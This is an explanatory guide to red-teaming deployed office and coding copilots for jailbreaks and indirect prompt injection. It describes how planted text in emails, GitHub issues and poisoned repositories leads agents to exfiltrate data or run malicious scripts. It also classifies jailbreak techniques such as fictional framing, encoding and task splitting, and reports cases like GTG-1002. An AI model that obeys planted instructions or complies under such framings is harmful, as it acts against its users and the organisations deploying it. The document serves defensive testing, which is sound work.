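# Testing deployed copilots for jailbreaks and prompt injection, before and after release

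## What copilots are and how they are attacked

A copilot is an AI assistant that a software company builds into a work tool, such as an email program, a word processor or a code editor. It reads the user's material and can act with the user's permissions. For example, it may draft a reply from last week's emails, file a ticket, or change source code and run it. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office copilot that works across Outlook, Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Teams. GitHub Copilot is a coding copilot that programmers use inside the editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code).

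Copilots face two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the copilot's own user gets it to do something that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection ("injection" for short), a third party plants instructions in content the copilot reads, so that it acts against its user. A developer has to test for both before release and keep testing afterwards, because models, tools and attack methods change while the product is in use. The scope of these tests depends on parts of the product that users rarely see, which are easiest to find by following a single request.

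### An office request, from words to action

Suppose a user types in a side pane in Outlook, asking a copilot to create a ticket in Jira (a task tracker) for the changes outlined in Jim's last email, due by the next maintenance date. This request is an example from Sanfilippo's *Copilot for Microsoft 365 Architecture*.

The core of the copilot is a large language model, a program that takes in text and outputs a likely continuation, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On its own, the model cannot read the mailbox or create a ticket, so other software has to provide both abilities. Microsoft describes the process in four steps. First, the app passes the user's prompt to Copilot. Second, Copilot searches for material relevant to the request, in this case Jim's email, and adds it to the prompt. The search is called retrieval, and Microsoft calls the whole step grounding. Third,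 Copilot post-processes the model's response, which includes running security and compliance checks and generating commands, here a command to Jira. Fourth, the result appears in the app, where the user can review it.

The model's context is everything it receives for one request: the user's words, the earlier conversation, the retrieved material, and the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt. In *How Microsoft 365 Copilot Works*, Connell calls the software that coordinates all this the "orchestrator". The equivalent in coding copilots is called the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, permissions, memory and approval prompts.

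According to Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt*, Copilot can draw on emails, files, chats, meetings, the public web and whatever the user attaches, but it can reference only work content the user already has permission to open. This rule keeps an employee from reading a colleague's salary file through the copilot, but it doesn't restrict who wrote the content. The user has permission to open a stranger's email in their own inbox, so the copilot can retrieve it as readily as one from a colleague.

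### A coding request, and the loop behind it

Coding assistants began as autocomplete. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) dates code completion to 2020–2022, chat assistants to 2022–2024, and agents to 2024 onward. An agent is a model that uses tools in repeated steps until a task is done. A typical request, from VS Code's *Use tools with agents*, is to find the cause of a project's failing tests, fix it, and run the tests again.

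*The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* (Kasper, 2026) describes how the harness handles a request. The harness assembles a prompt from the system prompt, the request, the project structure, the conversation so far, any custom instructions and memory from earlier sessions. It adds a list of tools with descriptions, such as tools to read a file, edit a file or run a terminal command. The model can only output text, so it calls a tool by writing a short structured message that names the tool and its arguments, for instance the terminal tool and the command that runs the project's tests. The harness checks the arguments, runs the command and adds the output to the next prompt. If a test fails, the model may call a tool to read the relevant source file in its next message and make an edit in the one after that, and then the tests run again. When a response contains no tool call,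 the loop can end and the user gets an answer.

One message from the user can therefore set off many rounds, and the harness rebuilds the prompt for each one. A comment in a source file that enters the context in the second round is still there when the model outputs a command in the third. Some text lasts longer than the session. According to VS Code's *Understand AI agents*, Copilot's memory can store facts about a code repository and share them with other people who have access to the repository.

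A permission check stands between the model's message and the action. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes three levels for Copilot sessions. Under manual permissions, which are the default, common read-only commands run automatically, while a risky command, such as one that deletes files, prompts the user to approve or decline it. Under assisted permissions, a second language model assesses each tool call, and the user sees only the calls that this model does not approve. "Allow all" runs everything without confirmation. If the user or the organisation has switched on a sandbox, it separately limits which files and network addresses terminal commands can reach, even after approval.

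Approval prompts and sandboxes are safeguards (protections outside the model), and they vary in strength. VS Code calls its automatic approval of terminal commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", because obfuscated commands can slip past the matching rules. The permission level also changes what a successful attack can do. With the same model and planted text, one user might see a suspicious command in an approval prompt and decline it, while a user on "Allow all" would learn of it only after it had run.

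### Why planted text can act as an instruction

A model can follow an order in a stranger's email that it was only supposed to summarise because it receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email as one continuous sequence of tokens.

Developers label each part of the model's input with role tags, special markers that distinguish the system prompt, the user's words, the model's own earlier output and the results of tools. They train the model to rank the system prompt above the user and to treat tool results as information rather than instructions. But this ranking is a tendency the model has learned from examples, and no mechanism in the model blocks a sentence in a tool result from affecting the output the way a user's sentence would.

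In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much role tags determine the role a model internally assigns to text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in five different role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify each passage's tag from the model's internal activations. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the tags' effect on the activations. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening. The model's own reasoning passages scored 85% as reasoning with correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was placed under user tags. The style of the text had therefore outweighed its label.

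Attacks also succeeded more often when the classifier measured more confusion. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The correlation could have other causes, but a further experiment narrows the possibilities. When the researchers reworded one kind of attack text to keep its argument but remove its imitated style, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

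Training still seems to help against familiar attacks. In the same paper, standard injections against an agent succeeded 0–2% of the time on every model tested except one small open model, where 26% succeeded. Ye and colleagues suspect that the models have memorised what common attacks look like and do not recognise where the text came from. Either ability would stop familiar attacks, but a model that truly tracked the source would also ignore a planted command phrased in a new way. The models tested date from 2025 and newer ones may resist better, though better resistance to known attacks would not by itself show which explanation is right.

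### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers have seen a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. If a program builds a query by joining its own code to text a visitor typed into a form, the visitor can include a fragment of code and get the database to run it. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the query with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database engine then treats that text as a value, whatever it contains.

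The name "prompt injection" comes from this parallel. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when instructed to translate a text into French, would instead output a silly phrase if the text contained an instruction to do so. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the term a day later and hoped for a similar fix, with instructions and data as separate inputs. A reader soon pointed out that one GPT-3 model already accepted them separately and was still vulnerable. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that such a fix looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current language model architectures.

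*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 note for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls comparing the two attacks dangerous. People with experience in web security tend to assume the problems are alike, which can undermine their defences. The note gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where one candidate has hidden a line of text telling the model to approve the application. A database engine separates instructions, which it carries out, from data, which it stores or uses in a query. A language model only predicts the next token, so detecting attacks, marking the data as data and training the model to prefer instructions all try to impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

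David C prefers to treat the model as a "confused deputy", an established term for a privileged component that a less privileged party tricks into acting for it. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable". He concludes that they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and should give up the use case if the remaining risk is too high. Because his argument rests on how current models work, he says only that prompt injection "may never be" fully mitigated. An auditor can rule out SQL injection in a web application by checking that every query is parameterised. A copilot has no equivalent property to check, so testers have to estimate how often attacks succeed.

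### Jailbreaks and injections

In the early examples, the attacker was usually the person typing. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker can be someone other than the user. They attacked Bing's chat feature, code-completion engines and their own applications built on GPT-4. For instance, when a user opened Bing Chat in the Edge browser's sidebar, hidden text on the current web page could steer the model.

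Greshake and colleagues classify the ways an attacker can deliver malicious instructions. The attacker can put them where a search will retrieve them, send them by email, hide them in an image, or trick users into pasting them. The possible harms include data theft, fraud, distorted summaries, and messages that spread like a worm through an email assistant that can both read and send. Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running a stranger's code. Their demonstrations were qualitative, so they show that such attacks are possible but not how often they work. Microsoft has since had to patch Microsoft 365 Copilot against one such attack, EchoLeak, which Willison (2025) describes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

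Suppose a company configures its office copilot to decline anything unrelated to work, and an employee gets it to write a limerick by presenting the request as a training exercise. This is a jailbreak, an attack in which the user gets the copilot to do something it should have refused. The harm falls on the company whose rule the copilot broke or, with a more serious request, on whoever suffers from the output.

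A supplier might email the same employee a price list containing a line that tells any AI assistant to end its summary with the word "pineapple". The employee asks for a summary, and the copilot adds the word. This time the supplier is the attacker and the user is the victim, and the attack succeeds when the copilot does something the supplier wanted and the user never asked for. A filter for harmful text would let the summary through because no content rule forbids the word "pineapple". It would also miss a more serious attack that made the copilot forward a file, because forwarding a file is an everyday action and becomes an attack only when someone else wanted it done and the user didn't ask for it.

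The attacker can be a third party even when the malicious instruction arrives in the user's own prompt. For example, a user might copy text from a website and unknowingly paste an instruction that a third party hid there into the chat.

People often use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" more loosely than this. Willison (2024) complained that people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. His definitions, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, are that jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted and untrusted text. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that OWASP and MITRE, whose catalogues of attacks many security teams use, file jailbreaking under prompt injection. Microsoft uses the terms user prompt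 injection attack (UPIA) and cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA), the latter for indirect prompt injection. A vendor's claim of "prompt injection protection" may therefore refer to either attack or both, and a buyer has to ask which.

### Three terms from testing

A red team is a group of people or a set of programs that attacks a system, with the owner's consent, to find its weaknesses.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attack's goal, or the share of scenarios in which the attack does so within a stated number of attempts. The rate means little unless the goal is defined. In one experiment, Ye and colleagues ran 100 attacks on an agent summarising a web page, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent uploaded a file of secrets to a remote server. If the agent had begun to comply and then stopped, the attack would have counted as a failure.

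A system card is the report on testing and safety that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 put the share of injections blocked at 88%, which Maloyan and Namiot advise reading with caution because it comes from the company's internal benchmark. The figure also may not hold for a copilot, because a system card covers the model as its developer tested it, and a company may deploy the same model with different instructions, tools and permissions. Kasper reports that VS Code gives different models different system prompts and editing tools, and that the team retunes these before a new model ships.

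## Mapping what deployment exposes

When a company deploys a copilot, it connects a model to a mailbox or a code repository and gives it tools and a user's permissions. Each of these can expose the copilot to attacks that the model's developer never tested. A tester therefore begins by mapping the deployed product's injection points, which are places where an outsider can write something the copilot will read, such as emails, code comments or web pages. The tester also maps what the copilot is allowed to read and do, and the possible routes for exfiltration, the movement of private data out to an attacker.

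### Drawing the map

Lecture slides from UT Austin describe every such attack as pairing an untrusted source, such as an email or a web page, with a "dangerous sink", such as the command line or the network, through which the agent can change or disclose something. A tester finds the sources by going through everything the copilot can retrieve and working out who can write to it, and finds the sinks by checking where the output of each of the copilot's tools ends up.

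The table below does this for two typical copilots. One handles mail and documents for an office employee. The other helps the maintainers of a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers host and discuss code. Anyone with a GitHub account can post an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed code change). The entries are examples, which a tester would replace with the actual product's settings.

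| | Office copilot | Coding copilot |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can write | Incoming emails, calendar invitations, suppliers' documents, web pages | Issues, pull requests, comments, third-party code, web pages |
| What the copilot may read | Mail, files, chats and meetings that the user can open | The repository, terminal output, access tokens stored on the machine |
| What it may do | Send mail, edit and share files, create tickets | Edit code, run commands, label issues, open pull requests |
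| How data can leave | Sent mail, sharing links, web searches, images and links in answers | Network commands, public comments and pull requests, build logs |
| What a person approves first | Mail to other people, but rarely searches | Risky commands, or nothing under automatic approval |
| What lasts after the session | Memory, edited files, calendar entries | Memory, committed code, instruction files |

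Any entry in the first row combined with any entry in the third or fourth is a possible attack to test. One test could check whether an incoming email can make the office copilot forward a file, and another whether an issue can make the coding copilot post an access token in a public comment. The table also works for jailbreaks if the tester treats the user as the outsider and looks for things the copilot could show or do that its owner has forbidden.

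The first row depends on whose copilot is reading. Nakibly and Babo (2026) point out in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that a project's maintainers write its README (the introductory file), and visitors' agents read it. Anyone can write an issue, and the maintainers' agents read it. A README is therefore an insider's text to the maintainers' copilot but an outsider's text to the copilot of a programmer who has just downloaded the project.

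### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two rules help a tester spot the most dangerous combinations on the map. The older is the "lethal trifecta" from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025): access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into fetching private data and sending it out. Both copilots in the table have all three.

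The routes by which data can leave the system are the hardest part to list in full. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, including one that loads an image or shows the user a link to click, because the web address can carry stolen text. Some routes look internal, such as email to the user's own inbox, which Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send without approval. Willison reported in May 2026 that opening such a message could leak data through the external images it loaded. A tester therefore has to follow each output to the point where a person or program opens it.

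Of the three, Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest to remove without making the product much less useful. ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode, which he welcomed, does this by limiting outgoing network requests. OpenAI warns that planted instructions can still reach the model in this mode and affect its behaviour or the accuracy of its answers.

The trifecta covers only data theft. An injection can also delete files, get bad code approved or falsify the summary of a contract without any data leaving the company.

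Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more of this damage by widening the third property. It names three:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta argues that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these in one session. An agent that needs all three should not act without approval from a person or some other reliable check.

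Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam telling it to forward the user's inbox to the attacker. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant process mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it without access to real data. To remove C, the developer can restrict it to trusted recipients or have the user check each draft. Each option has a drawback. An office copilot that couldn't read mail from strangers would be much less useful, so its developer will often have to rely on the user to approve drafts.

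In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison praised the rule for including changes of state. He then pointed out on Hacker News, as simonw, that Meta's diagram marks A and C together as safe, although untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm without any private data. On GitHub, Nakibly and Babo found eight attacks that tried to make an agent falsify its own verdict, such as by reporting that an issue had passed a security check. Meta could reply that a system whose verdict opens a security gate is itself sensitive and so falls under B, but then almost any system worth tampering with would fall under B, and A and C would rarely occur without it.

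The map should also treat memory as an injection point whenever outsiders' text can reach it. In *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on Meta's post, a blogger asked whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state, and guessed that it does not. The answer matters because the rule applies to one session at a time. Suppose a copilot reads a stranger's document in a session where it cannot send anything, and saves a planted instruction to memory. In a later session, it may read only trusted documents but have permission to send mail. Each session has two of the three properties, but together they give the attacker all three.

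Meta also says its rule does not protect against less severe outcomes, such as misinformation in an answer, and that a design that follows the rule can fail if the user confirms a warning without reading it.

### How exposure grows in use

The same model becomes more dangerous as it gains data and tools. In a chat with no private data, no tools and no way to load links or images, a planted instruction can do little more than produce a bad answer. Ordinary chat products may already have more access than that. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul got Anthropic's Claude chat to leak a user's name, home city and employer through its memory of past conversations and its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic has since closed the hole. McKerchar of the security company Sophos writes in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that a copilot's agent follows injected instructions with the user's privileges.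 The same email can therefore do more damage in a finance director's inbox than in an intern's, and testing only a new account with an empty mailbox will miss the difference.

Connectors and plugins extend these privileges to other services. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Willison warns that MCP encourages users to combine tools from different sources. One tool may read private files, another fetch web pages and a third post messages. Each can be acceptable alone, and no single vendor is responsible for the combination. A user can make the map wrong by installing a connector, even if the copilot's developer has changed nothing.

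The developer may also change the deployment without the customer choosing it. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on most plans of Claude Code, its coding agent. In this mode, an automatic check replaces most approval prompts, so the approval row of the map changes for anyone who keeps the default. An update to the model or its tools can have a similar effect with less notice, so it is a reason to test again.

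Whether automatic approval increases the risk depends on how well people use the prompts it replaces. Anthropic tested 1,053 paid developers by swapping one permission prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. According to Willison, only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of the same actions. User approval should therefore be mapped as a weak safeguard, at least for people who see many prompts. Anthropic also commissioned an outside test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. Willison accepts that the mode is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation of the injection claims. For example, he doubts that it could stop a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package before the tests.

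### The user's task and wording

Even when the copilot and the planted material stay the same, the user's request changes the risk. In August 2026, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues measured this in *Beyond the Payload* using repository poisoning, in which an attacker slips malicious code into a project that other people download. They took 20 real GitHub projects in four programming languages and planted a script that sends private data to a server. They put the script in the file that configures the installation for installation tasks, and in a test file for all other tasks. It runs when the agent installs the project or runs the tests, unless the agent notices it first, so the attacker does not have to persuade the model of anything.

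The agent received one of four tasks: install and build the project, run its tests, fix a reported bug, or add a requested feature. Zhu and colleagues also varied the wording of the request, the agent's standing instructions, and whether the script was in plain view or in a separate file. In all, they ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with the model GPT-5.4, 1,920 times. An attack succeeded if the server received the data. An alert meant that the agent explicitly flagged the planted content, warned the user or refused to run the script. A second model judged whether there had been an alert, and its verdicts closely matched those of human annotators on a sample.

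| Task | Attack success | Alert rate | Task completed and attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install and build | 24.9% | 34.9% | 50.0% |
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% | 34.9% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% | 44.7% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% | 36.7% |

Attacks succeeded about 5.3 times as often when the agent ran tests as when it fixed a bug. (The figure in the paper's text, 4.5 times, does not match its table.) A tester who tried only bug fixing would report a far safer product than one who tried only running tests. The agent raised an alert in only 1.3% of the bug-fixing runs, so the low success rate there does not show that it recognised the danger. Zhu and colleagues suggest that fixing a bug takes more selective work, which makes the agent less likely to execute the poisoned file.

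The gap between installing and testing has a different cause. In runs without extra standing instructions, the agent read the poisoned file less often when testing (72% of runs) than when installing (86%), but once it had read the file, the attack succeeded more often when testing (51%, compared with 26%). In one project, the agent inspected the installation file, found a suspicious command and warned the user. When asked to run the tests, it treated the poisoned file as part of the test equipment and carried on.

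The wording of the request had a smaller effect. The success rate was 25.8% with a plain request, 21.1% with a vague, chatty one, 20.5% with a very terse one and 26.5% with one full of typos. Only the drop for terse requests was statistically significant after Zhu and colleagues adjusted for the task and the standing instructions.

They explain this reduction in two incompatible ways. In one passage they say the agent explores the project more thoroughly and discovers the poisoned files, and in another they say it does less work and stops before reaching them. Their numbers fit the second explanation better. Terse requests produced slightly fewer alerts than plain ones, and the agent completed 54.7% of the tasks with terse requests, compared with 62.3% with plain ones. The share of runs in which the agent completed the task and the attack failed was also slightly lower with terse requests,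 at 40.5% against 42.5%, so they are no defence.

Security instructions didn't help much either. Adding them to a set of ordinary instructions raised the alert rate from 10.1% to 14.8%, but attack success fell only from 25.5% to 22.3%, within the margin of error. Alerts don't always prevent attacks, because an agent can warn the user after the script has run.

In a smaller comparison without extra instructions, running tests had the highest success rate for every agent and model. The rate was 44.7% for Codex with GPT-5.4 and 41.9% for Codex with the newer GPT-5.5. It was 13.1% for OpenCode, another coding agent, with GPT-5.4 and 12.2% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. The model alone doesn't explain the difference between Codex and OpenCode, since both used GPT-5.4. OpenCode completed fewer tasks and perhaps ran less of the code, which may explain part of the difference.

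All these agents ran without approval prompts, so the figures may overstate the risk for people who use approval prompts. For the riskiest task, though, a prompt might add little protection, because the user would see an ordinary command to run the tests they had just asked for.

### How much hostile text is out there

Zhu and colleagues planted an attack in every project, but to estimate the risk in normal use, a tester also needs to know how often a copilot encounters hostile text. Nakibly and Babo, of the security vendor Radware, measured this on GitHub in a November 2026 study. They scanned 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. About two thirds came from a complete collection of issues and pull requests posted between June and September 2026, and the rest from a partial archive going back to August 2025. They looked for HTML comments, which GitHub hides from human readers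 but an agent receives with the rest of the text.

Most hidden text has nothing to do with AI. Nakibly and Babo used two language models to pick out text aimed at agents, removed what GitHub had copied from projects' own templates, and checked the remaining 5,251 items by hand. This left 2,281 findings, or 16 per million items. In the manual check, they confirmed only 32 of the 1,019 items that the second model had labelled as attacks.

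They counted 43 attacks, or 2% of the findings and about one in 3.3 million items. In 67% of the findings, projects were coordinating their own agents, for example with a hidden note that one agent uses to claim a task so that others leave it alone. Another 16% steered what an agent writes, such as the language of its code reviews. The remaining 15% were defensive, mostly telling contributors' agents to keep out of sections reserved for humans.

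The map should also include harmless uses of hidden notes. Some projects use these notes to tell their agent that something is "approved", but the notes are plain text, so anyone who can comment can type the same words. Nakibly and Babo found 47 such markers, in ten projects, that recorded an approval, readiness to merge or a bypassed check. They saw no attacker copy one, and did not check whether the agents verify who wrote them. A tester can check this by posting a copy of a marker from an outside account.

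One in 3.3 million is a lower limit for GitHub, because the study left out visible attacks, source code and agents' instruction files, and the models may have missed some hidden attacks. It is also an average, and some projects were targeted far more than others. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were in projects belonging to six large technology companies, and four were in a single Google project. Nine named the agent's real tools or output fields, so those attackers had studied the project's setup first. Some attackers may have been security researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove an attack works.

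Nakibly and Babo then replayed the 43 attacks once against each of five models, using simulated tools. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest model, carried out eight of them (19%), and the other four models carried out none. Small models are a natural choice for agents that sort every new issue, so the most vulnerable model may also be the one that reads the most text from strangers. When the researchers removed the HTML comments, no attack succeeded.

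### Estimating a year's exposure

With a rate of hostile items and a success rate, a tester can make a rough estimate for a whole company. The following numbers are invented. Suppose 5,000 employees use an office copilot, and for each of them it reads 40 items from outside the company per working day. Over 250 working days that makes

5,000 × 40 × 250 = 50 million items.

If one item in a million is hostile, the copilot reads 50 hostile items a year. If 2% of those succeed, the company should expect an average of one compromise a year. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one compromise in a given year is about 63%.

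The expected number of compromises is proportional to each assumption. With GitHub's rate of one attack in 3.3 million items and the same 2% success rate, it falls to 0.3 a year. At that attack rate, GPT-5.6 Luna's 19% success rate raises it to about 3. Neither figure is a forecast for an office, where the outside items are mostly emails and documents, but the range shows how much the result depends on quantities that few companies have measured. A 2% success rate may look small in a test report, but the number of compromises also depends on how much the copilot reads. Under the original assumptions, the expected number is one in a hundred years for a pilot with 50 users and one a year for the full deployment, where the same copilot reads a hundred times as much.

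The estimate assumes that hostile items are rare and spread evenly over all users, but a targeted attacker concentrates them on one person. Suppose someone wants one employee's files and sends that person 100 different hostile emails over the year. These make up 0.0002% of everything the copilot reads. If each email independently has a 2% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The chance passes 50% at the 35th email.

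Real attempts are not independent. If the copilot reliably blocks an email, sending it again achieves nothing, but an attacker who can see what failed will change the next attempt. One of the attackers on GitHub did something similar, posting the same request twice in one project, the second time with its characters disguised to get past filters. The yearly average is of little use against such an attacker, and the tester needs to know how often an attack succeeds within a stated number of attempts.

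Successful attacks can also come in clusters, because all 5,000 employees use the same copilot. An attacker who finds an email that works on one employee can send it to the rest the same morning.

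## Listing the jailbreaks a user can try

A copilot's user can type anything, see the answer and try again, whereas an outsider can only plant text and hope the copilot reads it. A list of known jailbreak prompts soon goes out of date, because users keep finding new ones and developers train their models against the well-known ones. Testers do better to group jailbreaks into classes by how they get past a refusal, and to write new examples of each class.

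### Why models trained to refuse still comply

Developers train a model in stages, first to predict text from a huge body of writing, then to follow instructions, and then to refuse certain requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in this process.

Wei and colleagues call the first "competing objectives". The attacker words the request so that refusing would conflict with something else the model has learned. In one attack, the researchers told the model to begin its answer with a cheerful opening. The model followed this instruction because it looked harmless, then answered the harmful question because ordinary writing rarely contains a refusal after such an opening. When the researchers replaced the opening with a neutral greeting, the attack's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6% across 32 harmful requests.

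The second weakness, "mismatched generalisation", is that a model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training does. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols, but its safety training probably contained few requests in that form. GPT-4 answered 3% of the harmful requests in plain English and 34% when both request and answer were in Base64. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller and less capable model, answered only 3% of the encoded requests, mostly because it couldn't understand them.

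Combined attacks worked best, and one that drew on both weaknesses succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude v1.3. Claude almost always refused role-play prompts, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, and it even refused a harmless request under those prompts. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks worked on it. These success rates are out of date, but the result still shows that testing only one class of attack can make a model look much safer than it is.

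Researchers have not settled whether the two causes are the right ones. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of commercial models and had only indirect evidence. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes their account as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for such failures as poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) presents attacks that combine several techniques as evidence for mismatched generalisation. That evidence is hard to interpret because a combination may also succeed by putting more pressure on competing objectives.

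Wei and colleagues also argued that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself. The conflict between objectives comes from what developers train for, and a larger model gains new abilities that its safety training may not cover. Newer models seem harder to jailbreak. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor, including over longer sessions, but gives no figures. OpenAI credits new safety training methods, so the improvement doesn't contradict the argument about size.

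### Seven classes to cover

| Class | How it gets past a refusal | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional or professional framing | The user presents the request as a story, an exercise or authorised work | Competing objectives |
| Disguised or encoded requests | The user writes the request in a cipher, another language or an odd format | Mismatched generalisation |
| Many examples in a long context | The user supplies many examples of harmful answers, and the model continues the pattern | Probably both |
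| Gradual escalation | The user starts with harmless questions and moves towards the harmful one in small steps | Probably both |
| Splitting a job into parts | Each part looks innocent without the others | Neither: the model lacks the full picture |
| Repeated sampling | The user sends the same request, or slight variations, until one gets an answer | Neither: the output varies by chance |
| Machine-optimised text | A program searches for wording that makes a refusal less likely | Either |

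*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* places claims such as "for research" under competing objectives. Wei and colleagues place ciphers and translation under mismatched generalisation. The other causes in the table are inferences from how the attacks work.

Requests framed as drafts, mock-ups or exercises are hard for an office copilot to judge because so much ordinary office work takes those forms. A security department may want a fake phishing email for staff training, and a fraudster could request one in the same words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that, across several subject areas, the model's failures were concentrated in requests presented as a mock-up, fiction or role play. A tester should write two versions of each framed request, one from someone with a real need and one from someone using the framing as cover, and include differences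 that a copilot could reasonably notice.

Disguised requests are a particular problem for coding copilots, which handle encoded strings and unusual file formats every day. A developer therefore cannot have them refuse all such text. A separate filter helps only if it can read whatever the model can read. For this reason, Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

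*Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (Kumar and Maple, 2026) cites earlier work on attacks that use many harmful examples, gradual escalation, or machine-optimised additions to a prompt. Copilots make it easy to supply many harmful examples, because the user can put them in a long document or a folder of files instead of typing them into the chat. Few employees would run a program to optimise an attack, but any of them could paste in text that someone else's program had found.

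Testing for escalation requires conversations of several turns. In its election tests, Anthropic had a language model play a user who pushed a little further with each message, in 120 conversations based on 12 scenarios. Opus 5 behaved appropriately throughout 91% of the conversations, although it had declined all 300 harmful election requests sent as single messages. The two figures use different scoring rules, so they are only roughly comparable.

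Repeated sampling works because a model normally picks each token with some randomness, so the same request may be refused once and answered the next time. Anthropic's test of Opus 5's cyber safeguards accounts for this by giving an attacking model 400 calls per task, telling it when the safeguards block a call, and letting it go back to an earlier point in the conversation. Anthropic describes the resulting attack success rate as very low. Two outside groups tested some of the same example tasks. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker with 150 attempts per task and completed no tasks. Human testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one, with prompting so specific to the task that Anthropic doubts it would work elsewhere.

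### Harmful content written as code

A coding copilot can produce harmful content without stating it in the chat. Kumar and Maple tested this in GitHub Copilot between April and June 2026, with two Claude and two Gemini models. They took 204 harmful requests from three public collections and tried each one on all four models, making 816 attempts in each condition.

When the researchers asked directly in the chat, the models gave a harmful answer 8 times out of 816. The result was the same when they put the request in a data file or asked for the answer in a single code edit. In the fourth condition, they spread the request over a longer software task made up of ordinary-looking steps, and the models wrote harmful answers into the files they were building in all 816 cases. The researchers supplied the questions but not the answers, and the first harmful content appeared after about six exchanges.

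They counted an answer as a success only if it was specific, usable and responsive to the request, so a vague reply or a mere warning was a failure. By contrast, Hammurabi's Code, one of the collections they drew on, originally counted anything other than a refusal as harmful. Two experts labelled the 816 answers without knowing which model had written each one, and both labelled every answer harmful. Their agreement doesn't show whether they would have recognised a failure, because the set contained no refusals.

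The experiment shows that the attack works but not which part of it matters, because the long task differed from the other three conditions in several ways, including its length and the reason given for the request. Kumar and Maple also tested only one product. They withheld the exact prompts to prevent misuse, so their result is hard to reproduce. The harmful requests were public, so the models may have learned to refuse those wordings in chat. That would make the contrast larger than it would be with new requests.

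Even so, the difference between 8 and 816 is too large for these doubts to account for. A tester who reads only the chat would miss this failure. The test has to check the files the copilot writes and score the session as a whole, because the full harmful request may not appear in any single message.

### A jailbreak in a real attack

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described attackers who combined professional framing with splitting. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsored it. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

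According to Anthropic, the operators got Claude to help by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and presenting the work as defensive testing. Their software also divided the attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave these to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the instance that received it was not given the wider plan. Anthropic eventually noticed the campaign because the activity went on for so long.

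This method suits security work especially well because attackers and defenders do many of the same things. A company may hire people to break into its own network, and they run the same commands an attacker would. The difference is that they have the network owner's permission, which a copilot usually can't verify. A tester who sends only openly criminal requests will learn little about how the copilot responds to someone who claims to have that permission.

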